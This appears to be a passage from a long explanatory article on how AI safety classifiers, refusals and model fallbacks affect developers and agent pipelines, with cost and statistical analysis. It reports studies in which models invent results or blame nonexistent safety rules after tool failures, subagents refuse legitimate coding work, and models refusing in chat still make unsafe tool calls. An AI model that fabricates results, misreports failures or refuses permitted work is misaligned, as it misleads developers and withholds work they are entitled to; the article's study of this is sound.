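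Larsen leaves open whether larger or closed models behave the same way. The study also ran the models without a system prompt or a provider's classifiers, so its results cover only refusals produced by training. Every prompt was harmful, whereas a developer cares more about harmless requests. Responses to most of those are probably very stable, because a request to summarise a sales report, for example, doesn't look like a violation. Responses to the patching agent may be less stable, because its requests look a little like requests for exploits. These requests could resemble the copyright prompts, where it seemed unclear which rule the models should apply.

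Thinking Machines Lab's 80 answers came from a model with 235 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't remove numerical variation. Hyrax reported that "hello" switched Claude Code to another model in six sessions in a row, which would happen less than 5% of the time if the true rate were below about 60%. This suggests a stable cause rather than chance, but the evidence is weak because people are more likely to report a striking streak than an ordinary one.

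### How many runs a test needs

The patching agent's developer can measure the agent's refusal rate directly. If the chance of a refusal is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a refusal that occurs in 1% of runs, the developer needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Those runs would cost about $130 at Fable 5.2's list prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, using the earlier estimate of 30,000 input and 5,000 output tokens per test.

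Even a 1% refusal rate matters, because an agent that handles ten advisories a night will encounter a refusal about once every ten nights.

If a developer sees no refusals in *n* runs, they can be about 95% confident that the true refusal rate is below 3/*n*. For 100 runs, that limit is 3%. The formula overestimates the limit for small samples, but the exact limit is still 45% for five runs and 63% for three.

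Larsen's recommendation of at least three samples per prompt is compatible with this because it is meant for finding out what a model usually does. For Llama, one response matched the majority label 92.5% of the time across all temperatures, and the majority of three responses matched it 95.1% of the time. At temperature 0, one response matched it in 98.7% of cases. A developer can therefore learn from a handful of runs whether the model normally answers an advisory, but needs hundreds to rule out an occasional refusal.

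How the developer divides those runs among advisories also matters. The test suite described earlier runs 40 old advisories five times each. If all 200 runs are clean, the average refusal rate for those 40 advisories is probably below 1.5%. But tonight's advisory will be a new one. If the model always refuses one advisory in twenty, perhaps because they all contain a certain kind of crash code, a sample of 40 has about a 13% chance of including none of them, and repeating each test five times doesn't help. Running 200 different advisories once each takes the same number of runs and leaves almost no chance of missing them. Repeated runs of the same advisory are more useful after a refusal, when the developer wants to know whether it was a fluke.

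The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which they may not be. If the developer sends all 299 runs within a few minutes, they go through the same classifier version under roughly the same server load. Spreading them over a week covers more conditions, but the provider could change a safeguard halfway through. Like retries, the tests can also count against the account, and earlier runs would then cause later ones to fail.

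Chance also makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the developer runs one advisory 20 times on Monday with no refusals, and 20 times on Tuesday with three. This doesn't show that the classifier became stricter, because if nothing had changed and the three refusals had landed at random among the 40 runs, all three would fall on Tuesday about 12% of the time. With five refusals on Tuesday, the figure drops to about 2%, which is a good reason to investigate. A developer who runs such comparisons on 40 advisories every night should expect some alarming results by chance, and should repeat a suspicious test before blaming the provider.

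### Repeatable decisions can still be wrong

A developer with an open-weight model can remove nearly all of this random variation by fixing the seed and using batch-invariant code. *DiFR* notes that this works only while the model, software and hardware stay the same. A large provider may run one model on several types of GPU. On a hosted API, the developer can only measure the variation and plan for it.

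Providers have their own reason to want less variation between runs, because an attacker whose request is refused can send it again and may get a different answer. Larsen found 454 combinations of prompt and model in which the model had complied with a harmful request at least once. For half of them, an attacker would need about two tries or fewer on average. Since this counts only cases where the model had already complied, we can infer little from it about how safe the models are overall. But it helps explain why providers watch for repeated requests.

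Removing chance wouldn't make the decisions better. Suppose the model is 51% likely to start its answer to a harmless advisory with "Sorry" and 49% likely to start with "Here". With sampling, the agent gets a patch about half the time, and one or two retries will usually succeed. At temperature 0 on a deterministic server, it gets a refusal every time. The developer whose GPT-5 account couldn't send "Hello" in 2025 could reproduce the refusal, but that didn't help.

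Determinism also applies only to identical requests, and the patching agent never receives the same advisory twice. A new advisory, or even a new date in the system prompt, could change a close decision, so the agent's behavior could still surprise its developer on any night even if the model were deterministic.

Some variation is also informative. If the developer sends an advisory ten times and gets three refusals, the request is near the threshold for refusal, and rewording it might be enough to avoid them. The developer would get ten patches from a deterministic server and never learn that the request was near the threshold. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether, but that goes too far for anyone trying to debug a program.

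## How often legitimate requests are stopped, and who bears the cost

A developer can measure how often a provider's safeguards stop the patching agent. But before choosing a model, the developer must rely on published rates, which each measure something different.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session is a whole conversation or coding task and may contain hundreds of requests. If sessions averaged 20 requests and the safeguards stopped one request in every 20 sessions, they would stop only 0.25% of requests.

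Anthropic's 5% figure isn't a false-positive rate, because it covers every kind of intervention, including in sessions where people really were trying to build malware. Some press accounts obscured this. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* merged the figure with one scientist's report that a greeting had switched his model, though greetings were presumably a tiny part of the 5%.

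The session figure comes from Anthropic's launch post. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the technical report released at launch, adds rates for single prompts and test runs. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from two outside testers, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, and a third, who publishes as seconds0, tried 120 exam questions.

| Denominator | Share affected on Fable 5 | Source |
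|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Under 5% triggered a safeguard | Anthropic |
| Harmless prompts on sensitive topics | 0.01% got a refusal through the API, 0.49% with the Claude app's system prompt | Anthropic |
| Runs of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line coding | 20.9% fell back to Opus 4.8 | Anthropic |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis' index | About 8% fell back to Opus 4.8 | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
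| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% got a refusal | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Exam questions, from philosophy to virology | 36% triggered a block | seconds0 |

The lowest figure, 0.01%, comes from harmless prompts that Anthropic wrote in 16 policy areas and seven languages and ran with model switching active. If a classifier blocked a prompt and Opus 4.8 then answered it, the prompt presumably counted as answered, so the figure measures how often prompts went unanswered rather than how often a safeguard acted. The rate rose to 0.49% with the Claude app's system prompt, so a developer's own instructions might also make refusals more common.

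Results on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, suggest that interventions can lower the quality of a model's work. Anthropic ran each of its 89 tasks five times with Fable 5, and safeguards switched about 93 of the 445 runs to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, scored 88.0%. If the switched runs account for the whole gap, their success rate fell by about 18 percentage points. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests fixes to real software projects, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. The gap is probably smaller there because ordinary bug fixing looks less like hacking than command-line work does.

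The 36% block rate depends on which subjects the tester, seconds0, chose. The test used the first 15 questions in each chosen subject from MMLU, a widely used exam for models. Fable 5 blocked all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Including more philosophy questions would have lowered Fable 5's overall rate, but biology students would still have been blocked just as often.

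A block on an easy question could also be temporary. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch from Fable 5 to a weaker model the day after the launch, but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier, or the question may have been close to its threshold.

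Comparisons for newer models are less precise. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports, without giving rates, that the model's cyber safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. In Artificial Analysis' test of Fable 5.1, substitute models wrote 4% of output tokens. That figure can't be compared with the 8% of tasks on Fable 5, because a flagged task may need a much longer or shorter answer than an average one.

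### Why a small overall share can be large for one company

The first version of Fable 5's system card estimated that its safeguards on AI-development requests would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic removed the passage within days, when it replaced those safeguards, which were originally hidden from users, with visible ones. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the passage in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

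Suppose 10,000 organisations each send 100 requests a day, for a total of one million. If safeguards intervene in 0.03% of requests, they affect 300 a day. If all 300 come from 0.1% of the organisations, which is ten organisations sending 1,000 requests a day between them, the safeguards affect 30% of those organisations' requests.

The result depends on how much those organisations use the model. If each of the ten sends ten times as many requests as the average customer, the share falls to about 3%. In general:

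group's rate = overall rate × (group's share of interventions ÷ group's share of traffic)

A security or biology company can therefore have a much larger share of its requests blocked than the average customer. Fable 5's original classifiers would have blocked most requests from a company that asked mostly about molecular biology. Those blocks would hardly have changed Anthropic's average block rate, because most customers were writing code or emails.

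A classifier with a low false-positive rate can still wrongly block many users. Suppose 100 of a million requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 99 of them but also blocks 0.1% of the legitimate requests, or about 1,000. The provider can truthfully report that it blocks only one legitimate request in a thousand, even though about 91% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

The patching agent's developer needs to know how often requests that contain crash code and ask for a patch are stopped, and no published figure measures this. The closest is probably the 20.9% from Terminal-Bench, but that figure is for long runs in which any one of many steps could trigger a classifier.

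### GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced new checks for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it called its most capable yet for cybersecurity. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that the checks might affect developers and security professionals while OpenAI calibrated its policies and classifiers.

A week later, a paying Codex user noticed that the tool had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs, found that GPT-5.2 had produced the response, and posted the log entry on the forum Hacker News (*Ask HN*, 2026). The model's name had been in the data all along, but someone using Codex normally would have had no reason to look there.

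OpenAI had not finished adding notices to tell Codex users about rerouting. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quotes the company as saying that it planned to add them to all versions of Codex. The quoted statement also said that users could regain access by verifying themselves on a web page.

Some of the rerouting may have been a mistake. In another Hacker News discussion, posted by usefulposter, a commenter wrote that a bug had caused OpenAI to wrongly flag some users for cyber abuse, and that the company appeared to have fixed it. This secondhand account doesn't identify the bug or give the number of people affected. In a follow-up on *Ask HN*, a user complained that the problem had returned even though they had been verified.

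If the commenter was right, OpenAI was asking some people to prove their identity to get around its own error. Verifying customers doesn't fix a faulty check. We can't tell from these accounts how common the problem was, because people who never looked at their logs had little reason to complain.

In the API, OpenAI may respond to the same suspicion by temporarily limiting a developer's access to the model. The developer could lose the model for a while but would at least know that something had happened, whereas a Codex user kept working with a weaker model.

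### The August biology update

The narrower biology classifier that Anthropic announced on August 7, 2026 reduced biology-related fallbacks by an average of about 85% across the company's products in its own testing.

The classifier learns from a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and collected comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research, which could serve beneficial or harmful purposes.

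The 85% is the drop in the number of fallbacks, not the share of biology questions that now get through. If 1,000 questions had caused 800 fallbacks before the update, they would cause 120 after it. If they had caused 200, they would now cause 30. Anthropic's announcement gives only the percentage.

The average also doesn't show which users benefited. Anthropic expected the largest improvement for everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and some improvement for clinical work. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. A drug company might send 900 questions about molecular design and 100 textbook questions each month. If the old classifier blocked all of them and the new one allowed only the textbook questions, the company's fallbacks would drop by 10%, not 85%.

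Anthropic might not count the remaining 900 as errors. Its system card for Fable 5.1 describes false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", and Anthropic intends it to block professional drug design. The company could therefore eliminate every false positive by its own definition and still block much legitimate work.

The 85% reduction that Axios reported for Fable 5.1 in September is probably this same reduction, not a further one, because Anthropic gave that model the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

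### Who pays for a refused request

Since September, Anthropic has charged for refusals that occur before any output if they fall into one of three categories: `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction`. Other refusals before any output are still free, including those with no category. If a classifier intervenes after the answer has started, the developer pays for the input and the output produced so far, whatever the category.

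Anthropic says it charges for refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. When refusals were free, an attacker could keep sending variations of a request and pay only when one worked.

Suppose a request contains 30,000 input tokens and needs a 5,000-token answer. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which is twice the standard price of Opus 4.8, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 Safety Architecture Confirmed*. If the developer has chosen Opus 4.8 as the fallback and nothing is cached, the bill looks like this:

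| What happens | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answers | $0.55 | – | $0.55 |
| `cyber` refusal before any output | $0 | $0.275 | $0.275 |
| `bio` refusal before any output | $0.30 | $0.275 | $0.575 |
| Refusal after 2,000 output tokens, any category | $0.40 | $0.275 | $0.675 |

The last row assumes a non-streamed response, in which Opus 4.8 writes the whole answer again. The table also assumes that both models split the text into the same number of tokens, which they may not. In one of Anthropic's sample responses, the same request counts as 535 tokens for Fable 5 and 412 for Opus 4.8.

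An early `cyber` refusal halves the patching agent's bill, but the company gets a patch from a weaker model. A biology company pays slightly more for Opus 4.8's answer than it would have paid for Fable 5's, and more than twice what the answer would have cost if it had sent the request to Opus 4.8 directly. A company whose requests nearly always trigger the biology classifier should probably send them straight to an Opus model.

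A provider can cache text it has already processed and reuse it in later requests at a tenth of the normal input price. But each model has its own cache, so switching models during a long conversation means paying to store the history again. For an agent with 200,000 tokens of history, storing it for Opus 4.8 would cost $1.25 at the multiplier given by Bricken and colleagues, compared with $0.10 to read it from an existing cache. Anthropic gives developers a credit for the difference. Its own fallback tools apply the credit automatically, but developers who write their own retry code have to claim it. Batch jobs and refusals from Claude Haiku 5.5 don't qualify.

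The credit doesn't refund the refused request, which also counts against the developer's rate limit (the maximum amount of work an account can send in a given time). The fallback request counts against the substitute model's limit, and if that limit runs out, the API returns the original refusal. A company whose requests often trigger the classifiers therefore needs spare capacity on both models.

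Charging for refused requests may burden some legitimate users more than it deters attackers. At Fable 5's launch price, 100,000 probes of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,000, which a well-funded group could easily afford. A legitimate user whose agent sends 30,000 tokens of lab notes would pay 30 times as much per refusal as that group. Anthropic could reduce this burden by waiving the charge for an account's first few hundred refusals each month, while still charging for mass probing.

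Anthropic says it chose the three categories because it measures few false positives in them. Its developer documentation refers to low "volumes" of false positives, while its help page says these categories have the lowest false-positive rates. A low volume could just mean that few biologists use the model. That would be unsurprising, since the help page advises against using Fable for professional biology research. Neither page gives a number, so a biology company can't check whether the charge is fair to it.

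### Feedback, appeals and verified access

Anthropic asks people to report wrongly blocked requests through a "Send feedback" option and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. This may help future users, but it doesn't restore the blocked answer. Biology users waited about two months for the August update. The patching agent's developer would have to go through each night's refusals and report the mistakes.

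An appeal makes more sense after a provider restricts an account than after a single refusal, because a fallback model can answer a refused request long before a person reviews the case. An appeal can restore access if the reviewer agrees, but the developer may not learn what to change. One Codex user who received a cyber-abuse warning for a customer-record exporter appealed, lost, and still didn't know which prompt had caused the warning.

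Verified access helps people whose work really is dual-use. Under OpenAI's February programme, users could verify themselves for higher-risk security work, while teams that needed more permissive models had to request an invitation. OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits, but only to teams with a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software or critical infrastructure. A developer with a new project and no such record would not qualify for the credits.

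Anthropic's programmes may require a developer to change models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and future models as options for security teams that apply for advanced cyber capabilities, but it doesn't name Fable. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, so the agent's patches should be about as good, but its developer would have to change the model name and rerun the test suite.

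Biologists waited longer for access. In June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join an access programme "in the coming weeks". In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* still described launching a programme for scientists as a priority. By September, the company had an invitation-only Life Sciences Verification Program, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026). A lab that had planned to use Fable 5 over the summer would have had to use another model.

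Invitations and vetting favour organisations that a provider already knows or can easily check. A volunteer who maintains the image library in tonight's advisory may need the same patch as a bank's security team, but has no security department to vouch for the request. A more precise classifier helps that volunteer more than a verification programme does. One such improvement came with Fable 5.1, which lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities without applying for access.

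## What an intervention does inside a chain of agents

A volunteer who asks for one patch and gets a refusal can see that the patch is missing. In an agent pipeline, where model calls depend on the results of earlier calls, the refusal may reach only another program, and whether a person finds out depends on what that program does next.

### From a refusal to a clean report

So far, the patching agent has made one or two calls for each advisory. A larger company might divide the work. A lead agent reads the summary of each advisory and hands the full text to subagents, which are separate model conversations with their own instructions. One subagent searches the company's code for files that call the flawed function. If it finds any, other subagents write the patch and the test; otherwise, the lead agent closes the advisory.

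Tonight's advisory contains the ten lines of crash code, and a classifier declines the search subagent's request before the model writes anything. The function that runs the search expects one file name per line:

```python
def find_affected_files(advisory):
    reply = ask_model(SEARCH_INSTRUCTIONS, advisory)
    text = "".join(part.text for part in reply.content
                   if part.type == "text")
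    return text.splitlines()
```

A refused reply has no text, so the function returns an empty list, just as it would after a thorough search that found nothing.

| Who receives it | What arrives | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Search function | Status 200, stop reason `refusal`, no content | It ignores the stop reason and returns an empty list |
| Lead agent | An empty list | It concludes that no file is affected |
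| Nightly report | "Not affected" | It counts the advisory as processed |
| Engineer | "12 advisories processed, 0 errors" | Nothing, and the library stays unpatched |

One check would have prevented this, placed just before the function builds its list:

```python
    if reply.stop_reason != "end_turn":
        raise SearchIncomplete(reply.stop_reason)
```

The check has to be in this function because the function doesn't pass on the stop reason. The lead agent can't distinguish an empty list caused by a refusal from one that means the code is safe.

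Other checks could still raise suspicion later. The search could return how many files it read, since a search that read none of 400 files is clearly incomplete. The developer could also plant a file that calls the flawed function. If the search doesn't list that file, it has failed for some reason, even if the API reported a normal finish. This second check would catch many refusals written in prose and weakened answers that no API field marks.

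Developers can easily write the faulty version by accident. In sample code for its Agent SDK, a library for building agents, Anthropic checks for the `refusal` stop reason, prints a message and returns `None`, Python's empty value. The function also returns `None` if no result arrives, so a program that calls it can't tell the two cases apart from the return value, though someone watching the screen would see the message. The SDK can also attach the stop reason `refusal` to a result of type `success`, so a program that checks only the type would miss the refusal.

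The lead agent may have little to go on besides the subagent's report. Claude Code, for example, has a built-in subagent for exploring a codebase, and Anthropic explains that delegating to it keeps the exploration results out of the main conversation. This saves space, but the lead agent may not notice when the work behind the report is missing.

A refusal does less damage when a person reads it. In the Google forum thread *Agent subagent triggered false refusal for "vulnerability scanning"*, a developer describes asking the coding tool Antigravity to have a subagent check the developer's own static web pages for bugs and security issues. The subagent stopped at once, saying its guidelines prohibited "vulnerability finding, scanning, or analysis on concrete targets". The developer found this funny and slightly annoying. The function `find_affected_files` would have returned the same sentence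 as a file name.

### How small refusal rates add up

Even when refusals are rare, a long run is more likely to include one than a short run. If each call independently has probability *p* of being refused, the chance of at least one refusal in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 0.1% per call, about 18% of 200-call runs include at least one refusal.

| Refusal rate per call | 50 calls | 200 calls | 1,000 calls |
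|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 18.1% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 86.6% | Over 99.9% |

These figures hold only if the calls are independent, and they aren't, because refusals cluster on certain kinds of content. In 1,000 runs of 200 calls each, the same 0.1% refusal rate would mean 200 refusals. They would affect about 181 runs if scattered at random, but only ten if they all came from runs on sensitive advisories, with 20 refusals in each.

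Vals AI's tests of Claude Fable 5 show this kind of clustering. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall Vals Index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on graduate-level science questions by almost 38 percentage points. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic tells people who use the model for cybersecurity to expect "high fallback rates". An agent that writes sales reports might run for a year without a refusal, while the patching agent might run into several every night.

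If refusals were independent, the company could recover by rerunning every failed job, and only about 3% of jobs would fail twice. But when a particular piece of crash code causes the refusal, the second run will probably fail at the same point.

A developer can check the logs to see whether refusals are independent. If they were, at a rate of 0.1% per call, only about one in ten of the 200-call runs with at least one refusal would contain more than one. If most of these runs contain several, the developer should look for the content they have in common.

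### Why refusals cluster

Agents reuse text, so one flagged passage can affect many calls. Besides files and search results, the classifiers on Anthropic's newer models check memory (notes the model keeps between conversations) and content from connectors, which link the model to outside services. If the patching agent saved the crash code in its notes on Monday, those notes could trigger a classifier on Tuesday while the agent was working on a harmless bug in a calendar library.

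Each request also includes the conversation so far, so if the agent opens a flagged file at call 40 of 200, the remaining 160 calls may all contain it. Interventions on those calls would then share a cause, so the formula for independent events no longer applies.

Anthropic's sample code deletes every message to stop the refusals. This loses little in a short chat, but an agent that has worked for two hours would lose its record of what it had done, and might open a second ticket for the same flaw or redo a patch. Removing only the turn that caused the refusal is usually better. In an agent, that turn is often a tool result, so the program could replace the crash code with a note that the code was removed.

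Subagents can help here because each one starts a new conversation, so crash code that one reads doesn't automatically reach the others. This protection fails when they all receive the same troublesome text. *When Your Coding Agent Refuses to Edit Your Own Code* (Pico, 2026) discusses a bug report about a user who set five Claude Opus 4.7 subagents to work on different parts of a legitimate open-source project. Three refused to write code. Claude Code had attached a reminder to every file they read, which was meant to stop the model from improving malware but, taken literally, prohibited improving any code. The other two presumably read the same reminder and carried on, so chance or the details of each task also mattered. The user was left with a partly finished job, which can be harder to deal with than one that never started.

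Fallback can fail in the same uneven way because, as Anthropic notes, the setting doesn't carry over to model calls that a tool makes while it runs. If the lead agent starts its subagents through tools, its own refused request might be passed to Claude Opus 4.8, while a refused request from the search subagent would come back empty. The lead agent in this pipeline reads only summaries, so the developer would have protected the call least likely to be refused. Anthropic recommends setting up fallback on each request because a shared switch can stop matching the requests it is supposed to protect.

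Batch jobs hide refusals in a different way. Suppose the company submits 2,000 source files overnight, one request per file, and asks whether each calls the flawed function. If a classifier declines 30 of them, the results will still list all 2,000 requests as "succeeded". A program that collects only the positive answers will treat the 30 unread files as safe. Those files are also more likely than average to matter, since a classifier is probably most likely to flag files that handle malformed images or contain security tests. Because the fallback setting doesn't work in batches, the program has to find the refused requests by their stop reason and resubmit them to another model.

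Anthropic's hosted agents have a similar problem. A session goes idle after a refused turn, just as it does when an agent finishes its work. A lead program that collects the files once a session goes idle would therefore collect whatever existed when the turn was refused.

### What agents do with empty and partial results

In many pipelines, the subagent's result is read by a model rather than ordinary code, and the model might detect that something is missing. Several studies from 2026 tested this by breaking the tools that agents use. They simulated technical faults rather than safety interventions, but a lead agent that receives an empty reply may be unable to tell which of the two caused it.

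*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) used 12 simulated business tools that looked up information such as account balances and contracts. Singh replaced each tool's result with one of four silent failures: an empty list, a null value, a meaningless error code, or a nearly empty record. All four arrived with status 200, the code for success. Each of four models handled 30 routine requests under each type of failure, and 396 of the 480 runs produced a valid answer. In 56.6% of those, the model reported the failure as a real result, for example by saying "no transactions found".

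Some of these answers were reasonable, because a working database also returns an empty list when an account has no transactions, and the model had no other information. That makes the result more useful for designing a pipeline, since even a careful reader can't recover a distinction that the tool's output doesn't contain.

Singh also found the opposite mistake, in which a model blamed a technical failure on a safety rule. With a neutral system prompt, this happened in 1 of 396 valid runs (0.25%). When the prompt stressed privacy and data security, it happened in 15 of 380 (3.95%). Nine of the 15 involved medical records. In one, the model blamed privacy and security protocols for its inability to show a patient's allergies, although the tool had failed. A developer who read that answer would look for a safeguard that had never acted instead of fixing the database.

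The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3, all from 2024. The second finding is based on 16 cases. It shows that a prompt's wording can encourage invented policy reasons, but the rate could be very different in current models.

When a tool fails, an explicit error makes a model much less likely to respond dishonestly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that it could answer only with a tool, and made the tool fail. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value the tool hadn't supplied or blamed a restriction that didn't exist. None of the responses were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

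Across all eight types of failure, 14.10% of responses were dishonest. Adding a sentence to the prompt that required the model to report the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut this to 0.87%. Sethi and colleagues checked the prompts in nine agent frameworks, and none specified what a model should do when a tool fails, so developers can't assume that their framework already includes such an instruction.

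Newer models still make these mistakes. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents, including DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on tasks with real files and databases. Of 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 17.3% ended in a confident wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest rate, at 5.5%. Haiku 4.5 completed nearly as many tasks correctly, but its rate was 19.0%.

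The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool denied permission, the agents reported the failure or gave no result in 78.1% of runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, they gave a false answer in 38.3% of runs. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct figure was $48,750. Agents rarely repeated a request that had returned partial data, presumably because nothing about the data looked wrong.

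This suggests that in a pipeline, an answer cut off midway may be more dangerous than no answer. If a classifier stops the search subagent after it has listed three of six affected files, the list will look complete, so the lead agent will patch those three and close the advisory.

Kaynar and colleagues also added a second, stronger model to supervise the agent, together with code that checked the final answer against what the tools had returned. This reduced false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. But the supervising model made an average of 6.4 calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps. If the API already reports the refusal, passing that fact along takes much less computation than using another model to infer it.

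### What agents do with an explicit refusal

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when a search tool openly reports failure. They took a search index of Wikipedia and removed every passage that could answer a given question. An ordinary search tool would then return its best remaining matches, however irrelevant. Their modified tool instead returned a short message that it had found no reliable results.

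The message raised the average rate of abstention, meaning answers such as "unknown", from 24.4% to 83.7% for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly changed, with abstention rising only from 1.4% to 3.2%. They mostly answered from memory instead.

That can be sensible for a trivia question. In 39% of cases, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave a correct answer without a supporting passage. However, no model can remember which of a company's private files call a function. The experiment doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 would guess in that situation or say that it didn't know, so a developer shouldn't depend on either.

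The wording of the message also mattered. These are the average abstention rates for the three agents that responded to it:

| What the search tool returned | Abstention |
|---|---|
| The usual irrelevant passages | 24.4% |
| The same passages with a warning of low confidence | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A bare code, `NULL_RESULT` | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
| The code, the explanation and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

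The empty list worked as well as the bare code, which seems to contradict the story of the patching agent, but the two cases involve different kinds of question. "Who directed this film?" has no valid empty answer, so a model that receives nothing can infer that the search failed. "Which files call this function?" can have an empty answer, so the model can't make the same inference. Empty results are therefore most dangerous in jobs that look for problems, such as security scans, audits and fraud checks, where a failed search can be mistaken for a finding of no problems.

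The warning had almost no effect because the agents still had passages to work with. If a pipeline passes on a partial answer with a note that a classifier interrupted it, the note could be just as ineffective, which is another reason to discard the partial text.

For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, a system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when they lacked evidence worked better than the tool's message, but raised abstention only to 17.3%. The most capable agents in the test were among the least responsive to a refusal written as text, so a developer can't assume that a better lead agent will handle refusals more carefully.

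### Passing a refusal from one agent to another

Ordinary code should make the decision wherever it can, before a model has a chance to interpret the refusal. In the patching pipeline, the search would return a status and a reason along with the list of files:

```python
result = run_search(advisory)

if result.status != "complete":
    hold_for_engineer(advisory, result.reason)
elif result.files:
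    write_patches(advisory, result.files)
else:
    close_as_unaffected(advisory)
```

With this code, the lead agent can close an advisory only after a completed search. `run_search` should set the status to "complete" only if the stop reason was normal and the search covered every file it was supposed to.

Each step up the chain also has to preserve the status. If a subagent divides its work among further subagents and then summarizes the results, its summary may leave out the one part that failed. Code should therefore copy the status separately from the summary, and mark a combined result as complete only if every part is complete. If one search out of twenty is refused, the other nineteen can continue, as long as the final report states what is missing.

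*HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) describes a system for coordinating agents in which, roughly, each subtask returns a summary, a resolved or unresolved outcome, and references to its evidence. If a subtask reaches its time limit, it returns the findings it can support and lists what is still outstanding. The same format would work for a refusal, with the provider's refusal category added if there is one.

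The search subagent's report should leave out the text that caused the refusal. If the subagent included the crash code to explain why it had stopped, the code would become part of the lead agent's conversation and could cause refusals there too. The advisory's number is enough for the engineer to look it up.

### Refusing in text and acting through tools

A model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on matched versions of harmful requests, with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the matched run. Explicit safety instructions narrowed this gap for all five models but didn't close it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues,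 2026) likewise found that all eight open-weight models it tested refused harmful requests less often when tools were available.

The models in both studies had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to the largest commercial models. Because Gupta and colleagues compared separate chat and tool runs, their result doesn't show a model refusing and acting in the same reply. But it shows that a developer who tests an agent's refusals in a chat window may learn little about what the agent will do with tools.

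A pipeline shouldn't treat a model's written refusal as proof that nothing happened. If a subagent reports that it declined to delete a directory, the lead program should check the log of tool calls before it records the directory as untouched. For actions that are hard to undo, the developer can make the tool require a person's approval, which works whatever the model writes.

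## Whether safeguards should ever be hidden from the developer

A pipeline can report an intervention only if something signals that it happened. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with one safeguard designed to leave no sign that it had acted. Anthropic dropped this design within two days, after a public outcry, but it had a serious reason for hiding the safeguard that could also apply to others.

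### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic's launch post listed three areas in which Fable 5 would hand a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic promised to tell users each time. Only the 319-page system card described a fourth area, "frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models), in which Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness. The card's examples were pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of machine-learning chips.

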